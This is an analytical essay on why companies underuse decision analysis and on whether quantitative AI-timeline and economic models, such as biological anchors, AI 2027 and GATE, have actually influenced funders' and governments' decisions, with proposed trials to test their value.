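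This kind of follow-up would have improved the startup trials. They measured performance by the startup's revenue, so a founder who closed her startup and took a well-paid job looks no more successful than one who closed hers and found no work.

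## Why organizations make little use of decision analysis

A company can test decision analysis only if its managers are willing to use it. Most large companies now use the simpler parts of the method, but far fewer assign probabilities to what might happen and use them to make the decision.

### What companies use

The best figures come from surveys of chief financial officers. *The theory and practice of corporate finance* (Graham and Harvey, 2001) surveyed 392 of them, and *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) compared their answers with those of 461 companies in March 2020. The table shows the percentage of companies that always or almost always used each technique to choose projects. Large companies are those with revenue above $1bn.

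| Technique | Large, 2001 survey | Large, 2020 survey | Small, 2001 survey | Small, 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value | 85 | 77 | 68 | 40 |
| Payback period | 46 | 64 | 64 | 66 |
| Scenario analysis | 59 | 69 | 46 | 52 |
| Real options (valuing the freedom to wait or change course) | 28 | 38 | 26 | 40 |
| Simulation | 16 | 36 | 12 | 18 |

The use of simulation more than doubled among large companies. This increase is probably real, although only 85 large companies took part in 2020 and the margin of error on the 20-point rise is about 12 points. A different mix of companies could explain part of the fall in the use of net present value (NPV) among small companies, because about four-fifths of the companies in the newer survey were privately held, and private companies rely on NPV much less than public ones. The ten techniques in the comparison did not include decision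 trees or expected monetary value (EMV).

Gormsen and Huber cite surveys in which roughly 90 percent of large companies use discount rates to make investment decisions. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026), 83 percent used discounted cash flow for valuation. But a company can calculate a net present value (NPV) and pay little attention to it. Some finance chiefs told Graham that NPV is often used to support a choice made for strategic reasons, and in an earlier survey nearly half of American companies said that managers' gut feeling affected their investment decisions.

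Oil companies use probabilities more than most, but they too tend to use them for only part of the analysis. Of the 20 British operators that Macmillan scored, 15 routinely simulated how much oil a prospect might hold. None routinely simulated what the prospect might be worth, and only three did so occasionally. Typically, a company took one figure from the simulated range of reserves, such as the median, and based its economic forecast on that.

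This shortcut can reverse a decision. Suppose a prospect is equally likely to hold 10, 50 or 90 million barrels. Exploration costs £150m and reveals the size. Developing the field costs another £400m, and each barrel then brings in £10. In the middle case the field is worth £100m after development costs, which is less than the cost of exploration. A company that considers only this case therefore doesn't explore, although it has estimates for all three. The largest field would be worth £500m, and the smallest would be worth nothing because the company wouldn't develop it. The average over the three cases is (£0 + £100m + £500m) / 3 = £200m, so exploring is worth £50m more than it costs.

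### The argument that this is too little

People who call this underuse rely on three premises:

1. Decision analysis improves decisions.
2. The improvement is worth more than the analysis costs.
3. Organizations want better decisions.

If all three hold for decisions that organizations do not yet analyse, they should use the method more.

The first premise has better support in theory than in company data. In the oil example the improvement follows from arithmetic, but Haka and colleagues found no gain in stock returns when companies adopted more sophisticated methods. People also have to supply honest inputs. Graham repeats a banker's story that when oil cost $100 a barrel, energy companies would consider nothing worse than $80 in their five-year plans. After weeks of argument the banker got them to consider $70. The price soon fell well below that and stayed there for years.

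Whether the second premise holds depends on the size of the decision. If each analysis costs £50,000 and one in ten changes a choice, each changed choice must be worth at least £500,000 more, on average, to cover the cost. That is 0.5% of the investment in a £100m factory, but 50% of the investment in a £1m machine. Companies seem to understand this, since most of those Macmillan interviewed applied decision analysis only to projects above a certain cost. Marc Ross studied 400 energy-saving projects at 12 large manufacturers in the 1980s and found that most of the firms kept the analysis of small projects extremely simple, according to the summaries in *Author Index of Reviewed Capital Budgeting Articles*.

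Even Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of decision analysis, would reserve full analysis for a small minority of decisions. He guesses that of 10,000 decisions, 9,000 are obvious or trivial and 1,000 deserve careful thought. Of those 1,000, he thinks 50 (5 percent) should get a full analysis and 200 a partial one, while clear thinking is enough for the other 750. He estimates that only 10 now get any quantitative analysis.

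The third premise is that an organization decides as one person would. But shareholders may want better decisions while the manager who chooses the method wants a particular project approved. If this conflict matters, companies that tie managers' interests to those of shareholders should use the method more. Consistent with this, Graham found that companies used NPV more often when the chief executive's pay depended heavily on the share price. But larger companies may both pay executives in shares and employ more analysts, so the pay may not be the cause.

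### Six explanations tested in oil and gas

For *Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made* (2018), Newman, Begg and Welsh interviewed 34 senior staff in the industry and then surveyed 78 people, nearly all in Australia. Of those surveyed, 94 percent agreed that companies should use decision analysis for major project decisions, but only 50 percent agreed that companies do. The researchers recruited people they knew and asked them to suggest others, so the 94 percent may overstate support for the method in the industry.

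They tested six possible reasons for the gap:

| Proposed reason | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People do not understand the method well | Interviewees could name few of its elements | Supported |
| People rely mainly on experience and judgment | 55% agreed | Supported |
| Deadlines drive projects | 97% agreed | Supported |
| The method seems complicated | 32% agreed, 51% disagreed | Not supported |
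| Teams do not know what the decision-maker requires | 92% said teams spend time finding out | Not supported |
| Teams do not check decision quality early enough to plan their work | 57% said that they do | Not supported |

The evidence of poor understanding is the most convincing because it does not depend on what people say about themselves. In the survey, 90 percent disagreed that they were unfamiliar with decision analysis. Yet of the 19 interviewees who said they knew the six-part decision quality checklist, none could name all six parts and three could name none. On average, they named 2.4. This poor understanding also weakens the finding that people don't consider the method complicated, since many of them may have had something simpler in mind.

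The statistical tests establish less than the verdicts suggest. Three of the survey's seven possible answers expressed agreement, so people answering at random would agree with a statement about 43 percent of the time. Newman and colleagues tested whether significantly more respondents than that agreed. This can show that an opinion is common, but not that it explains why companies neglect decision analysis. For example, almost everyone said deadlines drive projects, presumably including people at companies that use decision analysis a great deal. A better test would compare how often projects under more and less time pressure got an analysis.

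Deadlines can also be a good reason to skip an analysis. If a project has an NPV of £200m, a three-month delay at a discount rate of 10 percent costs about £4.7m, far more than the analysts' fees. But Newman and colleagues cite research in which schedule-driven oil projects tended to take longer, cost more and produce less, so hurrying may not save time.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who began with opposite views of expert intuition, agreed that relying on experience is reasonable when people have faced many similar situations and received quick, reliable feedback. Fire commanders often meet these conditions, but people who approve oil fields usually don't, because each field is different and it takes several years to learn how well one produces. Experience is therefore a poor substitute for analysis in decisions of this kind.

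### Companies that want numbers and companies that want opinions

Macmillan found that company cultures differed sharply. In a "numbers-driven" company, an interviewee said that the boss wanted to see figures and have them justified. In an "opinion-driven" one, a project might go ahead because a colleague down the corridor gave it six out of ten. If staff there calculated a negative expected monetary value for a project that the managers liked, they could "fiddle the numbers", or the managers could overrule the result and call the project strategic.

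Managers in the opinion-driven companies often did not understand the analysis. One analyst showed his board a decision tree for nine projects with a combined expected monetary value of £50m. The directors concluded that their company was worth only £50m. But the figure was an average over many possible successes and failures, and the company could stop early if the first projects did well. Several companies trained new technical staff in probability but not the executives who would read the results.

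Other managers understood the method but disliked it because, when everyone can see which option ranks highest in the analysis, a senior manager has less room to choose another. One manager told Macmillan that blind faith was a better technique "because then you are the boss".

Some of the distrust was justified. One interviewee said he could change the estimate of recoverable oil by 20 percent, without breaking any rule, by altering the assumed relationship between two properties of the rock. He was competing with colleagues for the same money. A manager who cannot check such an assumption has good reason to discount the result, and may do better to ask someone he trusts.

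Macmillan considered managers' attitudes a main cause of low use. They probably are, but low use also affects attitudes. When managers ignore analysis, their staff have no reason to do it carefully, and careless work gives the managers more reason to ignore it. Interviews conducted at one time cannot show whether the attitudes or the low use came first. Her interviewees also blamed the lack of proof that the method is worth using, as Clemen did.

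### Distrust of algorithms

People may also reject a good method because they have seen it make mistakes. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, using either a statistical model or human judgment, and paid them for accuracy. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

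Later experiments show that the aversion varies between people and can be reduced. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate.

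These results are still relevant to decision analysis, although managers supply many of its inputs, unlike those of the models in the experiments. Managers who count every dry hole as an error will lose faith in a method that is working. The finding about adjustments also fits the case of the British manufacturer whose directors accepted a new product design after trying their own figures in the model. But in the experiments the model was better than the people. Executives who have watched oil fields fall short of their forecasts for twenty years can reasonably trust the next forecast less.

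### Company prediction markets

In a company prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, such as a product launching on time. If a contract that pays £1 trades at 30p, the traders collectively give the event about a 30 percent chance. In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a company they did not name. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25 percent lower. Google's market was somewhat too optimistic, but such inefficiencies generally shrank as traders gained experience.

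Prediction markets have produced good forecasts, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that businesses have been slow to use them for decisions. Google's first market, which opened in 2005, did not last, and employees started another in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted such markets for decades, suspects that managers dislike losing their excuses. A manager whose project is late can usually say that nobody saw the delay coming, but not if the market had put the chance of finishing on time at 20 percent.

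Hanson's explanation fits what Macmillan's interviewees said about discretion, but the gain in accuracy may also be too small to affect decisions. A 25 percent cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error by only 13 percent, because the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. If Ford's experts were typically wrong by 10,000 cars, the market would be wrong by about 8,700. That difference may not change how many cars the company builds. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how often a market price implied a different decision, and what managers did in those cases.

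### When it is sensible to do without

Graham argues that simple rules may work as well as any other method in a world too complex to optimize. In a 2018 survey, finance chiefs said they could rely on only the first two years of their plans, down from about three in 2013. Their forecast ranges were also too narrow. In 2019, revenue fell below the company's own 10th-percentile forecast at 28 percent of the American companies he surveyed, instead of the expected 10 percent. If the later years of a forecast are little better than guesses, a rule that ignores them, such as payback, loses less than textbooks claim.

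Payback can also protect a company that is short of cash. Of the two £10m machines described earlier, the one with the higher NPV returned £3m a year. If the company has borrowed the £10m and must repay it after two years, that machine will have earned only £6m by then, and the company could go bankrupt. A full analysis that included the loan would lead to the same choice, but calculating payback takes much less work.

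Sparse data are a weaker excuse for avoiding decision analysis than they seem. James Mao interviewed executives at eight companies in 1969 and concluded that their real difficulty was finding a reliable probability distribution. That is a good argument against an elaborate simulation, but the executives still had to choose, and a rough calculation can show whether the missing data would change the decision. In the £10m drilling example, a rough range for the chance of oil was enough to decide.

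A company has more reason to skip analysis when it can reverse the decision cheaply. A retailer unsure about a new price can try it in three shops for a month. If the worst result is a loss of £20,000, a £50,000 study makes no sense, and the trial will probably provide better information.

Sometimes agreement matters more than precision. If two partners both want a factory, one for the profit and the other for the jobs, asking them to weight profit against jobs could start a quarrel over something that does not affect the choice. But a need for agreement can also be a reason to use analysis. Macmillan quotes the management researcher Ann Langley, who observed that formal analysis may become more important when power is shared by people "who cannot quite trust each other". The chief executive of the company with the lowest score in Macmillan's ranking phoned staff directly to ask what they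 thought. That company may have needed formal analysis less than one whose directors had never met their geologists.

### Cheaper analysis with AI

AI tools could change these sums, since a language model can draft a decision tree or write a simulation in minutes. If the cost of an analysis fell from £50,000 to £5,000, a changed choice would need to gain only £50,000, instead of £500,000, to justify the analysis, and many smaller decisions would become worth analysing. It is unknown whether companies are analysing more decisions as a result. The detailed surveys by Graham and by Newman and colleagues predate these tools, and the 83 percent who used discounted cash flow in 2026 may have used it just as much before the tools were available.

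Computing was already cheap when Macmillan did her interviews, but one company still did not simulate its economics because of the work of collecting cost estimates from other departments. Its representative feared that "the system would break down" under the extra load. AI may help with that work, but it is less likely to help where a manager would rather not know the answer.

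## How quantitative models of AI futures have entered decisions

Researchers have also modelled the future of AI itself, partly to help funders and governments decide how to prepare for it. Most of these models start from computing power. Developers get more of it each year by buying more chips and paying less for each calculation, and they find algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer calculations. "Effective compute" combines all of these gains. If it grows by the same multiple every year, then

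years to wait = log(effective compute needed / effective compute today) / log(yearly multiple)

An AI system that needs a trillion times today's effective compute would be 12 years away if effective compute grew tenfold each year. Nobody knows the required compute or the growth rate well, so modellers enter a range for each and combine them, much as in a Monte Carlo simulation of an oil field, to get a probability for each date. Some models also estimate how much work AI would take over and how fast the economy would grow.

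People often cite a model that had no influence on them. A model can also influence people without changing what they do, for instance by making them more confident. Showing that a model changed a decision is hardest, because there is seldom a record of what people would have decided without it.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that the foundation's views mattered because it had $20bn, probably most of the money in AI safety.

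Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI by comparing the training with biological processes, which she called anchors. She described the method in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). Three of her six anchors assumed a neural network about ten times the size of the human brain, which would take between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³. The highest anchor was the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her compute estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

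The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, an input that attracted much less attention than the anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses an analysis by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. Cotra assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by 200 percent. She had warned readers that she spent the least time on this input, and she based it mainly on one paper about image recognition.

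For example, an AI that needs a trillion times more effective compute would be 22 years away at Cotra's growth rate and 12 years away at the measured rate. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would cut the wait to 13 years. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. Crox put the measured growth rates into this model and got 2030.

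The model is easier to fault for overconfidence than for its date of 2050 for AI that speeds up growth tenfold. No event up to December 2026 can show that date to be wrong, and some people still expect such AI in the 2040s. However, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out that Cotra entered some growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which makes the distribution of dates too narrow. A distribution that is too narrow can mislead a funder, who may care less about the median than about the chance that AI arrives early.

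### Whether it changed Open Philanthropy's grants

Cotra told Filan that the decision she had in mind was how much the foundation should spend on AI risk and which projects it should fund. The foundation wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years, meaning a probability in the tens of percent. If so, it would spend more on AI risk and could aim its grants at particular institutions and technologies. If transformative AI was at least 30 years away, it would favour slower projects, such as working with high school students or trying to influence political parties.

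The report supported the case for expecting transformative AI early, but by Cotra's own account it confirmed a choice the foundation had already made. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the foundation's support for the field to 2015. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw this work, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. The report may still have been worth commissioning, just as a seismic survey can be worth its price even if the company then drills as planned.

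Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thinks the report had far more influence and that its influence was bad. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that beliefs like Cotra's had controlled the foundation's funding. He recalled staff telling him that his institute should expect them to judge its applications on that basis.

Karnofsky replied that a 10 to 50 percent chance of AI by 2036 had been more than enough to motivate urgent action. He had also spent much of his time thinking about what to fund if AI was only three, five or ten years away. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work meant for the case where AI arrived within 30 years, because many staff believed they could do more good if AI came early.

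This argument can make a forecast almost irrelevant. Suppose one grant would do 20 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late, while another would do 1 unit if AI comes late and none if it comes early. With a 10 percent chance of early AI, the first grant has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the second 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The funder should choose the first unless the chance of early AI is below about 5 percent, so moving the median forecast from 2050 to 2030 would not change the decision.

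Other decisions depend on the median. A funder that wanted to spend $3bn evenly between 2020 and the arrival of transformative AI would spend $100m a year if it expected AI in 2050, but $300m a year if it expected AI in 2030. But Karnofsky does not wish the foundation had spent faster, even assuming that powerful AI is now a year away. He argues more generally that people can make good decisions with mediocre predictions, just as a trader can know whether to buy a share without working out a full probability distribution for its price.

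Yudkowsky also objects that researchers learn what a funder believes and tell it what it wants to hear. If so, a forecast could shape research even if the foundation never used it to choose grants. One researcher whose centre had Open Philanthropy funding recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee refused to tell him their view on a question, to avoid influencing grantees. The researcher accepted that some grantees may have conformed anyway.

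Both sides rely mostly on memory. Yudkowsky did not name a grant that the report had changed, and Shlegeris said he had given evidence for only some of his claims. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) asserts that the report probably made policies worse, but gives no example. There appears to be no public record of Open Philanthropy making, refusing or resizing a grant because of the report.

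Citations are much easier to find. More than 100 posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which Cotra announced the report and warned that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also lists the report in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. In 2023 it ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI timelines and risk, and referred to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". This is evidence that beliefs about timelines influenced its grants, but many of those beliefs were older than the report. People close to the foundation also tended to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, according to a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

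Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* gives the report a more modest role. A rough bound was enough to answer the foundation's question about the next 10 to 20 years, but would not be enough to decide how fast to spend.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed

Cotra's report influenced Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project. He went through its spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo did not admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

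*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. One model behind it forecast when AI would outperform the best human programmers, with a median of December 2028, and another forecast how fast AI would improve after that. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the first model to contain mistakes nobody had found. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Someone who planned around the model's median would have used a date more than a year earlier than Lifland's.

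The successor, the AI Futures Model, forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months of the model's release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

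At first the forecast depended on the "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The predicted date depends heavily on the shape of the time horizon's growth curve. Suppose the time horizon has to double ten more times, and the first doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes that long, the wait is 50 months. If each takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the wait is about 22 months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's forecasters acknowledge that people strongly disagree about the curve's shape and that different shapes can lead to vastly different predictions.

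They therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

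months to wait = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21

The date is less sensitive to the curve's shape, but it still depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. The table applies the same formula to other estimates in the update.

| Source of current uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 3.5 months | 9 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 5 months | 21 |
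| METR's study, high figure | 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| METR's study, low figure | 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, thinks its figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic staff probably overestimated their gains. A government that needs two years to pass a law would act too late in the first two cases but in time in the others.

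Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams, since he chose the inputs for all three methods. He and his colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

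They also graded *AI 2027* against events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story. The section on coding automation in early 2026 was close. But the story had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and a survey found no rise in public attention to AI. They calculate that at three-quarters of the predicted speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so the central forecast is still untested in December 2026.

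*AI 2027* was more a warning to the public than advice on a particular decision. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, but he did not name a decision it had changed. It is unclear whether the scenario has changed any government's policy or any company's plans.

The newer model is better suited to informing policy because it simulates the training of the leading AI system, so its users can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay progress. However, its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. An official who wants to know the actual chance of an Automated Coder by 2028 still has to estimate how likely governments or companies are to slow development.

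### GATE and the economy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a model that forecasts AI's economic effects. *GATE* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents it as a way for researchers and policymakers to explore different paths for AI and the economy. In the model, investment in computing power makes AI capable of more tasks, and the resulting growth funds more investment. Users can change the assumptions on a website and see the results.

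The default settings gave world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which astonished the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). World output normally grows by about 3 percent a year, so growth would have to rise more than sevenfold almost at once, which looks very unlikely.

Epoch's researchers were more interested in what produces rapid growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with people who think growth could exceed 30 percent a year. In GATE, rapid growth occurred more easily than the researchers had expected, and it justified much larger investments in AI. Companies have increased their spending since then, but they were already doing so before GATE existed, so the increase is not evidence that GATE influenced them.

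A finance ministry would find it hard to base a budget on the model. An economy growing at 23 percent a year would be almost eight times as large after a decade, while under Acemoglu's estimate it would hardly change. To choose between plans for those two futures, the ministry would need to know how likely each one is, and that likelihood depends on inputs that economists dispute. Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial. He still valued it as "a starting point to argue about" and expected it to have a real impact.

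GATE also becomes less useful as AI approaches the ability to do all work. In the model, training mainly serves to increase the share of tasks that AI can do, so spending on training falls to zero once AI can do them all. In reality, companies might keep training AI to do things that no human can.

It is unclear whether any policymaker has used GATE to make a decision. Epoch AI later used it to test whether an AI system could build a working copy of the model from the paper and the website. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the model as having more than forty parameters and sometimes being unstable, which made the test suitably difficult.

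## What would show that AI forecasting models improve strategy and funding

There is little public evidence that models such as GATE and the AI Futures Model have changed decisions, let alone improved them. A study could test whether a funder, company or government makes better decisions with such a model than it would with expert judgment alone. The experts in the comparison should be free to read trend charts and argue with each other, as they would without a model.

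The claim depends on the same five links as for any other decision method, and evidence could count for or against each one.

| Link | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model | Dated records show staff consulting it before they choose | Staff open it afterwards, to illustrate a decision |
| Its forecasts are accurate | It beats trend lines and expert panels on questions fixed in advance | It does no better than either |
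| Its output changes the choice | People who see it depart from their recorded intentions more often than people who don't | Both groups change their minds equally often |
| The new choice is better in expectation | Experts who don't know which choice came from the model prefer it | They prefer the original choice or see no difference |
| Results improve | Disputed cases do better when the model's choice wins a coin toss | They do no better, in a trial large enough to detect a useful gain |

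### Accuracy against trends and panels

Extending a trend line takes almost no effort, and its forecasts are surprisingly hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend line either.

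The simple algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. AI changed quickly, and the forecasters underestimated its progress. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25 percent, and the superforecasters 10 percent. These results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same general progress in AI raised all four scores, so they are closer to one test than to four.

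Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
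| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The median forecasts missed the four benchmark scores by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4bn, gives only $19bn. This difference is a concern for funders and governments because their decisions usually depend more on AI's effects in the world than on its test scores.

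In spring 2026 the institute asked another panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of the year. The figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A trend line gives the same answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With 8.4 months left in the year,

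1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so the panel and the long-run trend were probably both too low. A model of AI futures could be most useful in a case like this, because if it represents AI speeding up its own development, it might predict a breakthrough or a plateau that a trend line can't. The most informative questions are therefore those on which the forecasting model and the trend line disagree.

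The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It has not yet tested whether a trend line would have been closer. The figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and giving every prediction equal weight raises the average pace to 75 percent. On task length, progress ran at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model but 66 percent of the pace in the graph the project had published, which contained an error. Outsiders could avoid such disputes by recording the exact forecasts, the weights and the rival trend line before the results come in.

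General-purpose AI systems are now a third alternative to a specialized forecasting model. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. This may not carry over to decisions about AI policy, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds little evidence that success on such benchmarks generalizes. But a foundation can cheaply ask one of these systems its own questions, and a specialized model that forecasts no better is not worth much extra money.

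### Whether the forecast could matter, and whether it did

Even an accurate model can't improve a decision if no plausible forecast would change it. A funder can check this before paying for the model by writing down which forecasts would lead it to choose differently.

Suppose a fast programme does 10 units of good if powerful AI arrives early and none if it arrives late, while a slow programme does the reverse. The funder thinks early arrival has a 40 percent chance, so it prefers the slow programme, which is worth 6 units on average. It expects a well-calibrated model to report either 20 or 60 percent, with equal probability. At 20 percent it would keep the slow programme, worth 8 units, and at 60 percent it would switch to the fast one, worth 6. The expected good with the model is therefore 7 units, 1 more than without it. But if the fast programme did 50 units of good when AI arrived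 early, the funder would choose it after either forecast, and the model would add nothing.

Many forecasts fail this check because nobody designed them for a decision. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* says one of the main obstacles is writing questions that would affect important decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a highly ranked forecaster who gave it up, complains that people start with forecasting and then look for a problem it could solve. In a comment on its LessWrong copy, someone who worked on the yearly AI surveys said the surveys were meant to show how fast AI was moving relative to expectations and who forecast it best, not to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions.

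If a forecast could change a funding decision, a funder can test whether it does by having staff record the choice they intend to make, look at the model, and record their final choice. For a second, randomly chosen group of proposals, staff see a one-page trend summary instead of the model, because people sometimes change their minds just from looking at a case again. If 10 percent of choices change with the summary and 20 percent with the model, the funder needs about 200 proposals in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 300 proposals a year, that would take 16 months.

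The nearest existing experiment, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), measured beliefs rather than choices. People with AI experience rated statements about AI before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly. A funder's staff might respond more to a model they can adjust, but this result is a reason to measure the model's influence on their decisions instead of assuming it.

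The institute's chief executive argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that forecasts have informed important decisions, including AI companies' safety policies, but that most of the details are confidential. A commenter replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same without the forecasts. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without a record of what the companies had intended. The best public example of forecasts informing a decision is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The 2022 tournament had predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon be too easy, and the foundation told the institute that this played a part in the call. However, those forecasts came from people, not from a quantitative model.

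### A trial at a foundation

Suppose a foundation receives 300 proposals a year, and its panel and the model disagree on 10 percent of them. The trial described earlier, which settles each disagreement with a coin toss, needs about 126 disputed cases to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. At 30 disputes a year, collecting them would take about four years, plus two or three more for the last projects to produce results. Five foundations of the same size could together collect the cases in 10 months.

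Models of AI futures forecast dates and growth rates, so the foundation also needs a rule that turns a forecast into a recommendation. The panel could estimate how much good each project would do if powerful AI arrives within five years, and how much if it arrives later. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, then

value of a project = p × good if early + (1 − p) × good if late

One project might do 10 units of good if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while another might do 4 and 7. If the probability *p* that AI comes early is 50 percent, the first project is worth 6 units and the second 5.5, but at 30 percent they are worth 4.4 and 6.1. The analyst should apply the rule once with the model's *p* and once with the panel's own. Otherwise an improvement might come from the arithmetic, which the panel could do without any model.

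The trial's weakness in this example is that all the disagreements come from one number. A model that expects AI earlier than the panel does will favour short-term projects in every disputed case. After 126 coin tosses, the foundation might know quite precisely that short-term projects did better, but that would show only that a single forecast came true. The trial would be more informative if the model made separate forecasts for different fields, such as cyberattacks, biology and employment.

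The modellers will also revise their model during those four years, as the AI Futures Project did several times in 2026. The foundation would then be testing a policy of following the latest version.

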